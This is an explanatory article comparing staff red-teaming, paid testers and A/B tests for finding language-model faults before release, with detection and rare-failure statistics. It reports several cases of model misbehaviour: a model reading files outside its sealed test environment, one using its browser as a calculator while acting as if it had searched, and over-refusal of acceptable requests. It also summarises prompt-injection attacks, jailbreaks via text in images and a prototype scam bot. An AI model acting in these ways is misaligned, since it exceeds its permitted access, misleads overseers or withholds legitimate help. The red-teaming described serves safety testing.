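# Staff red-teaming, A/B tests and paid testers: comparing ways to find an AI model's problems before release

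## Three ways of having people test a model before release

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have people test each new model before releasing it to everyone. The testers look for pain points, which are recurring behaviours that harm, mislead, obstruct or annoy users. These range in severity from helping with a weapon to repeating a phrase until it becomes irritating. In November 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whether the best way to gather large-scale data about pain points was internal testing, testing with a specific group, or A/B testing, in which a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions and compares the results.

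In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei said that Anthropic uses more or less all three methods. Hundreds of employees "bash the model" by trying to break it and talking to it in various ways. External A/B tests follow, and the company sometimes pays contractors to interact with the model. Even then, he said, the model refused things that it made no sense to refuse.

At the time of that interview, Anthropic had almost 1,000 employees and had just released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, several generations behind its current models. It still uses many of the same methods, according to its *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks that it published that September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic pays workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, judge safety and attack the model. It also hires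 specialist firms to break its safeguards, and it monitors its own staff's experience with the model before release. Much of the work is done by machines. To check for misbehaviour such as lying or getting around restrictions, experts read hundreds of transcripts, while the company generated tens of thousands for targeted tests.

### The "certainly" evaluation

Amodei also described an automated evaluation, which is a fixed or machine-generated set of test prompts scored without a person in each conversation. An earlier Claude model often opened its answers with "Certainly", so Anthropic built an evaluation that measured how often the model said the word. If the next version said it less often in answer to the same questions, the fix had worked for that word. Amodei called this whack-a-mole and asked what would happen if the model switched to "definitely". Anthropic had hundreds of evaluations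 by then, but he said it had still found "no substitute for a human interacting with" the model.

Counting a word only tests for a problem that somebody already suspects. The word is also only a symptom. If training has rewarded eager openings, removing one of them doesn't undo the effect of that training, so the score can fall to zero while users are as irritated as before. A broader evaluation, such as one that grades answers for filler of any kind, would catch "definitely" too, but it would still miss a habit that nobody had thought of as filler.

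Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions placed before every conversation in its apps, and they give a rough record of the verbal tics it has tried to suppress. One for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the programmer Willison (2024) quoted that August, told the model to avoid "Certainly!", "Of course!", "Absolutely!", "Great!" and "Sure!". A later prompt in Anthropic's *System prompts*, which names the October 2024 model, forbids caveats such as "I aim to be direct and honest". By September 2026 the banned words were "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", as Willison (2026) pointed out in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*. These are different models with different training, so the list doesn't prove that suppressing one tic caused the next, but it does suggest that testing for an earlier model's tics is a poor way to find a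 new model's.

OpenAI had a similar problem with its models, which from GPT-5.1 onwards put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. Many faults show up as a sharp drop in an evaluation score, but this one did not, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After the November 2025 launch, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to add the word to the check. This gave OpenAI its first measurement of the habit, which showed that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch. Staff noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

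Counting later helped explain the habit that people had noticed. Two thirds of the goblin mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, and OpenAI then found that the training reward for that personality favoured creature metaphors.

### Descriptions and numbers

Qualitative evidence describes what a behaviour is like, while quantitative evidence measures how often or how strongly it occurs. The system card for Fable 5.1 contains both. In one quantitative test, Anthropic sent the bare model harmful requests in seven languages, and 94.67% of its answers did nothing to further the harm, compared with 97.09% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. The test reveals a decline that a casual user would never notice, but the percentage alone is of little use to a trainer.

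For qualitative evidence, Anthropic had policy experts read transcripts of longer conversations. They reported that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set, and that it was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to voice an extremist persona once a user had presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Trainers can act on these descriptions, but can't tell from them whether one user in a hundred or one in a million will encounter the problem.

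Fridman had asked for data that was not anecdotal. Amodei said that what people complain about loudly on social media differs a good deal from what users care about statistically. He thought most frustration concerned things like code that the model left unfinished or wrote badly, while a vocal minority objected to needless refusals, apologies and verbal tics. That is a fair reason not to let complaints set priorities, though, as with the goblins, complaints may come before anyone has thought to measure the problem.

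### Who tests, and how

The three methods differ in who tests the model, what the developer asks of them, how their conversations with the model arise, and what record those conversations leave.

| | Staff testing | Paid testers | A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer's own employees | Contractors, crowdworkers or outside experts | A random share of real users |
| What the developer asks of them | To attack the model, or to do ordinary work with it | To attack it, converse with it or rate its answers, following instructions | Nothing beyond their normal use |
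| What decides the conversations | The employee's hunches, or the day's work | The instructions and the tester's ingenuity | Whatever the users came for |
| Usual record | A written report, often with the conversation attached | A report from an attacker, a rating from a conversation partner | A behavioural metric, such as how often users press "thumbs down" |

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. It appears in two of these columns because both employees and paid outsiders do it. Red-teaming by outsiders can be quite formal. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes campaigns in which the company picks testers to suit the risks it wants to probe, decides which version of the model they get, and gives them an interface, priority areas and rules for documenting what they find. Other paid testers don't red-team.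 They may instead do side-by-side comparisons, in which they see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins.

Of the four differences, how the conversations come about matters most for interpreting the results. If a red-teamer breaks a model in four attempts out of ten, the attack success rate is 40%. This rate doesn't estimate prevalence, the share of ordinary conversations in which the behaviour occurs, because the red-teamer was trying to produce the behaviour. An A/B test uses ordinary conversations, so its results do provide evidence about prevalence, at least for behaviour that visibly affects what users do. It can miss flattery, for example, because a user whom the model has flattered into a bad decision may give no rating or a thumbs up.

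None of the methods finds every problem. Amodei said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a person can talk to a model 10,000 times and still not see some of its behaviours. A short formula can express how likely a test is to catch a fault, based on how rare the fault is and how many conversations the test includes.

### Dangerous answers and unhelpful ones

Amodei illustrated the balance a developer wants with a model that refuses to help make and distribute smallpox but will help with a graduate virology class. Helping with the smallpox request would be dangerous because it could contribute to serious harm. Refusing the virology student is merely unhelpful, like giving an answer three times too long or apologising repeatedly. The distinction matters for testing because one dangerous answer may be enough to hold up a release, while an annoying habit is a problem mainly when it is repeated.

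Reducing a model's harmful answers can also make it refuse more requests that it should answer. Anthropic's September 2026 figures compare results for the bare model with results using the system prompt of its consumer app, which includes safety instructions. With the prompt, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless answers to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Its rate of over-refusal, meaning refusal of requests that are sensitive in subject but fine to answer, rose from zero to 0.34%. Both rates rose for all four models that Anthropic tested both ways.

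That is probably a good trade, but the two percentages come from different sets of prompts, and their practical effect depends on the mix of requests the model actually receives. Suppose it receives 100 acceptable requests on sensitive subjects for every harmful one (an invented ratio). Then among 10,000 acceptable requests and 100 harmful ones, the prompt prevents about five harmful answers and causes about 34 needless refusals. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the five answers would have been.

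The figures also leave out the safeguards Anthropic adds to the released model. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, these safeguards sent certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Anthropic's Dianne Penn called the setting "deliberately more conservative" in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and some legitimate scientific and security work would go to the weaker model as a result. An over-refusal rate measured without those safeguards won't include the problems this causes for users such as biologists.

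It is sometimes debatable which kind of fault an answer shows. Fable 5.1 did worse than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, on harmful requests, and most of the gap concerned illegal drugs. In one scenario, the bare model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged answers like this, though many of them discouraged drug use and a nurse at a needle exchange might consider some of them good. Willison found a new paragraph in the app's system prompt that rules out specifics on dosing and administration and refers people to harm-reduction websites.

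Fixing one annoyance can also cause another. Amodei said that a model trained to apologise less may become rude or overconfident elsewhere. A model penalised crudely for long answers may stop partway through writing code and leave a note that the rest goes here. Anthropic had a problem similar to the second in April 2026. To make a wordy new model more concise, it instructed Claude Code, its coding tool, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing found no regression, so Anthropic shipped the instruction. After users complained of declining quality, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and performance dropped by 3% on one of them, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after shipping it.

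### The order of the tests

Practice varies, but the main steps before release are fairly stable. In Amodei's 2024 account, pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) often takes months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, partly using people's preferences between answers. Early partners try the model, and then the company and outside testers, including the American and British government AI safety institutes, test its safety. OpenAI described a broadly similar process after it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

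Automated evaluations run alongside this testing because they are easy to repeat. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called snapshots, and can run the same tests on each. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 continuously through post-training and gave outside evaluators different versions, with and without the training that makes the model decline harmful requests. Which version testers receive affects what they can find. OpenAI explains that an early version without protections can reveal what new abilities make possible, but won't necessarily show gaps in protections the company hasn't added yet.

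Staff and paid testers work on these unreleased versions, and their findings feed into the automated tests. After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI decides which examples violate its policies or call for new policies, and it can turn good data into evaluations that it repeats on later models. Automated evaluations therefore often start with something a person noticed. Outsiders remain useful even to a company with many automated tests. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including Fable 5.1 reading files outside the sealed environment where a partner was testing it.

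In pilot use, staff or a few outside partners do their ordinary work with an unreleased model. This overlaps with the other methods. For example, Anthropic gave some customers early access to Fable 5, and they ran their own tests. Pilot use does not always lead to general release. In April 2026, Anthropic judged the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview too great a jump for general availability and gave access only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

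The A/B test usually comes last, and it is already a limited release. Amodei said that Anthropic ran such tests only occasionally, typically very close to launch and for a very short time. Shortly before the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, some people said that Claude had got a lot better. He explained that a fraction of users had been talking to the new model for a day or two. If it had had a dangerous fault, those users would have been the first members of the public to encounter it, so developers try to find such faults with staff and paid testers first.

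## How the chance of finding a problem depends on the test

Suppose a fault appears in each test conversation with probability $p$, and that whenever it appears, someone notices and reports it with probability $d$. A single conversation then produces a report with probability $pd$. If the conversations are independent of one another, all $n$ of them pass without a report with probability $(1-pd)^n$, so the chance of at least one report is

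$$1-(1-pd)^n \approx 1-e^{-npd}$$

The approximation is good when $pd$ is small. It depends only on $npd$, the expected number of reports. A test expected to produce one report has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a test expected to produce three has a 95% chance.

The same formula covers staff testing, A/B tests and red-teaming, with different numbers in it. Take a fault that occurs in one ordinary conversation in 10,000 (all the figures in this table are invented):

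| | Conversations ($n$) | Chance of triggering the fault ($p$) | Chance of a report if it appears ($d$) | Expected reports | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff doing ordinary work | 20,000 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1 | 63% |
| A/B test | 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Attackers | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 18 | over 99.99% |

The A/B test covers five times as many conversations as the staff do, but it is much less likely to expose the fault because hardly any user who meets it will tell the company. The attackers hold only 2,000 conversations, but they are trying to trigger the fault and know what it looks like. They are nearly certain to find a fault only if they are looking for it. Someone trying to get weapon instructions out of a model is no more likely than anyone else to trigger an irritating phrase, and is probably less likely to report it.

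In Amodei's example of 10,000 conversations, a fault that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations on average has a 37% chance of never appearing, and a fault that occurs in one in 100,000 has a 90% chance. Even someone who noticed everything in those conversations would miss a fault that never appeared.

Independence is a strong assumption, especially for $d$. In the staff row, each employee who meets the fault has an even chance of reporting it. Suppose instead that either everyone at the company would recognise the behaviour as a fault or nobody would, with equal probability. The average $d$ is still 0.5, but the chance of a report drops from 63% to 43%. With ten times as many conversations, a report would be almost certain in the original case but still no more than 50% likely in this one. Verbal tics and flattery are probably closer to this second case, since colleagues tend to share a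 sense of what counts as a fault. Similarly, if a fault occurs only in Thai and no employee writes to the model in Thai, $p$ is zero for staff testing, however long it goes on.

### Why an attack success rate is not a prevalence

In the table, attackers trigger the fault in 1% of their conversations and ordinary users in 0.01%, so the attackers' rate is 100 times too high as an estimate of prevalence. Developers can't correct for this by always dividing by 100, because the factor varies a great deal, as OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's rate of disallowed answers in sampled ChatGPT traffic with its rate on "challenging prompts", which are real users' prompts that had drawn bad answers from a model before. OpenAI selected these prompts because they cause failures,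 which distorts the rate in the same way as live attacks would.

| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 real responses | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Sexual content was the most common of these four failures in real use, though the model failed more often on the challenging prompts about violence and harassment than on those about sexual content. Results on the challenging prompts also predicted changes between models poorly. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the failure rate on the challenging prompts moved in the same direction in seven of them.

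An attack success rate can mislead even as a measure of how easy a model is to break. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rate depends on which harmful requests the attackers start from, who or what judges success, and how many tries count as one attack. For example, the detection formula gives a 64% success rate for an attack that works on 2% of tries if testers count it as a success when any of 50 tries works.

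*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five small open-weight models. Each model received 313 plainly harmful requests, with no tricks to get around its refusals. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests got a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74.0% got at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%, a difference that testing one predictable answer per request would not have revealed. An attacker might use a script to repeat a request 10,000 times, though few ordinary users would.

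### When a test finds nothing

A test that finds no failures still puts an upper bound on how common the failure can be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and statisticians call the result the rule of three.

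*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) gives an example of how little a test that finds no mistakes can settle. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to avoid a security mistake when writing code that compares two secret tokens. After the training, 2,000 attempts typically produced no mistakes, which puts the upper bound on the mistake rate at 0.15%. But the same was true before the training, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It had, but showing this took a few hundred thousand attempts.

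When people can overlook a failure, the rule limits $pd$ instead of $p$, so the upper bound on $p$ becomes $3/(nd)$. With the invented figures above, 20,000 staff conversations with no reports put the fault's rate below 0.03%. An A/B test of 100,000 conversations with no reports only puts it below 0.3%, a limit ten times higher even though the test is larger.

One report may not be enough to get a new fault recognised. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search of ChatGPT conversations would reliably pick out a new kind of misbehaviour if it appeared at least ten times. They sampled about 700,000 conversations and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. They could therefore rule out only kinds more common than about 0.003%, or one conversation in 35,000. The rule of three would have given about one in 233,000, though it allows a larger chance of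 error for each kind.

The rule doesn't hold for attackers who adapt, because it assumes independent draws from one fixed source. Many of an attacker's 2,000 attempts are variations on an idea that has already failed, so together they may provide no more information than a few dozen separate ideas. The source isn't fixed either, since the next attacker can start where the last one stopped, find a trick that works half the time, and publish it for others to copy. So 2,000 failed attacks show only that this team did not break the model in the time it had, not that fewer than 0.15% of future attacks will succeed.

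Staff conversations have a milder form of the same problem. Two hundred conversations about one employee's coding project provide less information than 200 conversations drawn at random from users.

### Estimating what remains unfound

The detection formula covers a single fault, but a developer deciding whether to keep testing also wants to know how many kinds of fault nobody has found. Two teams testing the same model separately can estimate this with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. Ecologists catch, mark and release some animals, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

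Suppose one team finds 40 types of fault and the other finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all faults, and its total is 30, there must be about 100:

$$\frac{40 \times 30}{12} = 100$$

Between them the teams have found $40+30-12=58$, which leaves about 42 unfound.

The estimate assumes that a fault one team finds is no more likely than any other fault to be found by the other team. If the teams think alike, this assumption fails and the estimate is too low. For example, if there are really 100 types, 50 obvious and 50 obscure, the first team might find 36 obvious types and 4 obscure ones, and the second 27 and 3. Their totals are still 40 and 30, but because both found mostly obvious faults, they should have about 20 in common. The formula then gives 60 types in all. The teams have found 50 between them, so they would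 conclude that about 10 remain, when the true number is 50. Two teams of engineers from the same company might well overlap this much. If the developer instead gives the teams separate subjects, they will have few faults in common and the estimate will be too high.

A count of fault types also doesn't measure how often users will meet them. The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose staff file 200 reports, and 14 of the fault types appear in only one report each. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next report has a $14/200=7\%$ chance of describing a new type. This is because if any one of the 200 reports had arrived last, it would have described a new type only if no other report described the same fault, which is true of 14 of them. If the 200 reports came from 20,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation produces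 a report of a new type is about $14/20{,}000$, or 0.07%.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, argue that this probability matters more for a release decision than the number of undiscovered defects does. Ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The Good-Turing estimate, which they describe as a conservative upper bound, is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples, so a developer with few reports who treats it as an upper limit will be wrong almost half the time.

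What the estimate measures also depends on where the reports come from. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas contrast users' reports with fuzzing, in which a machine feeds a program random inputs until it crashes. The estimate then describes the machine's next crash. Reports from red-teamers likewise give the chance that the next successful attack is of a new kind. That helps the developer decide whether to keep red-teaming, but it is little evidence about ordinary users. Neither Good-Turing nor capture-recapture can account for a fault that nobody recognises as one.

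### How large an A/B test has to be

An A/B test can also detect a fault without anyone reporting it, through a change in a metric such as the share of ratings that are "thumbs down". The difficulty is that these shares fluctuate by chance. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists, and experimenters commonly aim for 80%. To compare rates $r_1$ and $r_2$, each version needs about

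$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)\,]}{(r_2-r_1)^2}$$

ratings. The square brackets hold the random variation in a single rating from each version, added together. The 1.96 is the number of standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the difference) that the observed difference must exceed if the test is to raise false alarms only 5% of the time. The 0.84 is the extra margin needed for a real difference to clear that bar 80% of the time.

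Under the formula, detecting a rise in thumbs-down from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 163,000 rated responses for each version. The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of responses needed. Detecting a rise to 1.05% takes about 637,000 for each version, while a rise to 2.0% takes only about 2,300.

Users rate only some of the responses they get. If they rated one in 100 (another invented figure), collecting the 163,000 ratings would take about 16 million responses from each version. The test would actually need more, because several ratings may come from the same user, and these are not independent. A company with enough traffic can collect this many within the day or two that Amodei described, but a small developer can't.

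The formula also shows why A/B tests are better at finding widespread annoyances than rare disasters. Suppose a fault occurs in one rated response in 10,000 and every user who meets it presses thumbs down. If the fault raises the thumbs-down rate from 1.00% to 1.01%, detecting the change would take almost 16 million ratings for each version. Detecting a mild irritation that adds one thumbs-down per 1,000 ratings would take about a hundredth as many.

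### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

The rule of three gives the same bound whether the model came close to failing or not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, tried to use the near misses. Language models answer with some randomness, so a request that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The researchers call this chance the request's elicitation probability. If request $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$ and the model answers each of $n$ requests once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

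$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is the detection formula with a separate $p$ for each request and a judge who notices every problem. Most of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest $p$, and a small test probably won't include the worst requests that users will send later. The forecast uses the highest values of $p$ in the test to estimate how high $p$ will be for those later requests.

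It converts each probability to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. If the points lie near a straight line, the researchers extend the line to rarer requests. A straight line means each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast for the worst request in 10,000 is about $10^{-2.7}$, or 0.2%, and for the worst in 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.7%.

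To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most experiments, the harmful answer was one particular sentence, whose probability they could compute directly from the model.

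The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off, though many of these errors involved very small probabilities. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude, or about 250-fold. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Low forecasts are more dangerous because they understate the risk. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of the instructions, the average error was about a factor of 1.5.

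The main weakness is that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, whereas real users are more varied. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They show mathematically that the forecast can be far too low when later use includes a rare, risky kind of prompt that the test missed, or when the line through the scores bends upwards beyond the test. They propose training the model until the forecast fits it. In their two main experiments this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60 and lowered the worst risks, but they have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters,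 far smaller than the leading ones.

Other researchers make failures common enough to count, then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample its answers, and weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. An answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original gets a weight of one hundredth. The method matched the results of direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Reichherzer and colleagues instead reverse and exaggerate the change that safety training made to a model until failures are frequent, then extrapolate back. Their estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate in 37 of 41 cases, and the method worked for rates as low as about one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled answers.

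This all depends on the altered model failing in the same way as the original. A reader of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a related method, gave a counterexample. If the unsafe version calls people "numbskull" and the original model's rare insult is "buffoon", making the model less safe only makes "numbskull" more common, so the estimate for insults comes out far too low. Reichherzer and colleagues had a similar problem with reweighting, which worked well on short pieces of code that could fail in only one way but was sometimes very inaccurate on longer ones that could fail in several.

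These amplification methods also require access to the model's internal workings or its probabilities for each word, which outside testers often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the model's answers. The researchers define a series of increasingly severe events and estimate the chance of reaching each from the one before. If there are three steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one is reached, the final event has a probability of one in 1,000. Estimating the three larger chances takes far fewer trials than waiting for the rare event. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce enormously long answers. But the prompts are artificial strings of words, and the researchers say the results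 don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

Williams and colleagues come closest to measuring, before release, how common a problem will be in real use. Their method, deployment simulation, takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement, and uses another model to grade the result. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For disallowed content that also had a set of challenging prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the prompts.

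The simulation was worse at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst error was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI can probably reduce.

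Sample size is a larger problem for dangerous faults. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The detection formula gives only about a 10% chance of finding it, even with a perfect grader.

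## Testing by the developer's own staff

Employees usually get a new model well before anyone else. Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it in April 2026. During such a period, some employees attack the model in planned sessions, and many more use it for their normal work and report whatever goes wrong. Ordinary work with Mythos Preview exposed serious faults that a careful round of planned tests had missed.

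### A staff attack, step by step

The testers start by choosing a snapshot. While training Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, Anthropic found that some snapshots did better in tests of weapons knowledge and others at hacking or working alone. To be cautious, it considered the scores of every snapshot when judging the model's dangerous abilities. Findings about faults are harder to carry over from one snapshot to another, because later training may remove a fault that testers found or introduce one they had no chance to find. A report therefore needs to record which snapshot it describes.

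Testers may also get a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual safeguards and refuses much less. This lets them test what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals. In one automated test, Anthropic told models to run a voter-suppression campaign on simulated social media. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored a median of 29.5 out of 32, while the fully trained version refused the task.

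Next, the testers decide what to look for. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team starts with a harm that could happen in the real world and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. The team considers what the model can do and where people will use it. A small model that can't read encoded text isn't worth attacking with encoded instructions, and a model that summarises patients' records poses more risk than the same model used for creative writing. The testers also choose a role to play, such as a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into trouble by accident.

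They then record each finding under fixed headings. The table applies Microsoft's headings to a test of a model that accepts images and text.

| Heading | What the testers record | The image case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application they tested | A model that takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text |
| Actor | The person they were playing | A user seeking illegal content |
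| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The steps someone would need to repeat the attack | Write the instructions on top of an image, then send the image to the model |
| Weakness | What allowed the attack to work | Too little safety training |
| Impact | The harm that could follow | The model produces content that could help with illegal activity |

The model usually refused the same kind of request when the testers typed it, so the record may also help the developer decide where to add safety training.

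Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a tester who gets a bad answer may not know how often the prompt would get the same answer, why the prompt worked, or whether the answer counts as harmful. A conventional security flaw is usually easier to reproduce, explain and rate. Testers can estimate the frequency by repeating the prompt. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's testers wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the pictures by hand. Fifty pictures are enough to expose a strong bias but not a slight one, because chance alone can move an even split by about 14 percentage points in either direction.

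Deciding what counts as harmful takes judgement. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can grade answers for hate speech well enough, but they relied on specialists for subjects like medicine, hacking and weapons. The red team's job is to identify risks, and the product team is responsible for fixing them.

To turn a finding into an automated evaluation, the testers collect or generate variations on the prompt that exposed the problem and decide what counts as a failure. A program then sends the prompts to the model, and a grader scores the answers. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT does much of this. The developer can run the same set of prompts on every later snapshot, but has to keep adding to it because a model that resists known attacks may still fail on new ones.

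Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests Anthropic's models, used an automated attacker to plant malicious instructions in material that Claude Sonnet 5 read while coding. The attacker succeeded in 0.3% of attempts across 40 scenarios. Another attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 19.47% of attempts on the same scenarios.

### Microsoft's tests of 100 products

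Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the team carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Those products are old by now, so their weaknesses are poor evidence about current models, though the lessons about method have probably lasted better.

The team's handwritten prompts often worked as well as more sophisticated attacks, such as using a model's internal workings to calculate an input that will push it towards a chosen answer. Those calculations take a lot of computing and usually require full access to the model. The team also found faults outside the model. One video-processing product used an outdated component, and an attacker could have exploited it with a specially made video file to reach internal resources. A tester who only talked to the product's language model would not have found this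 flaw.

Instead of attackers, testers in some sessions played users in distress, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who intended to harm themselves, to see how a chatbot responded. Staff who only try to break a model will miss the harmful content that ordinary users get by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that such content is probably worse when a user gets it this way than when an attacker extracts it, and that most safety research overlooks the accidental case.

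The team also looked for harms that no existing test covered. Because newer models might be more persuasive, it built a prototype of an automated scammer by connecting a language model to tools that recognise and produce speech. This proved that someone could build such a system, but a prototype can't measure how many people it would fool.

Microsoft's testers sometimes lacked the expertise they needed. They worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, for example, to write guidelines for testing with distressed users. The testers also tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Microsoft had done the post-training only in English, yet the models' refusals and resistance to attack carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave open whether this would hold for languages with less training text, and they point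 out that what counts as harm can depend on the culture.

One round of testing is rarely enough, because a fix may introduce a new fault. Microsoft put its Phi-3 models through several rounds of red-teaming and fixes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues support their eight lessons with five case studies but don't count the faults the team found or those that turned up after release. Their account is good evidence of what staff can find but almost no evidence of how much they miss. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and research across the industry and concluded that companies may well use red-teaming effectively internally, but that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on "security theater". Outsiders learn very little from a company's announcement that it has red-teamed a model unless the company also says who attacked which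 version, for how long, and what problems they found.

### The 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let its employees use a new model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They could use it in agentic tools, which let a model carry out tasks by running commands and editing files, sometimes without asking permission for each step. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that Anthropic worried it might damage the company's systems. For the first time, Anthropic kept a new model out of these tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it. The model's system card describes the test and what it missed.

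Specialists in alignment (making models behave as intended), interpretability (studying their internal workings) and security ran about a dozen lightweight tests in parallel:

- In an automated audit, another AI model put Mythos Preview through simulated situations. The team also audited a version in which it had suppressed the internal signs that the model suspected a test.
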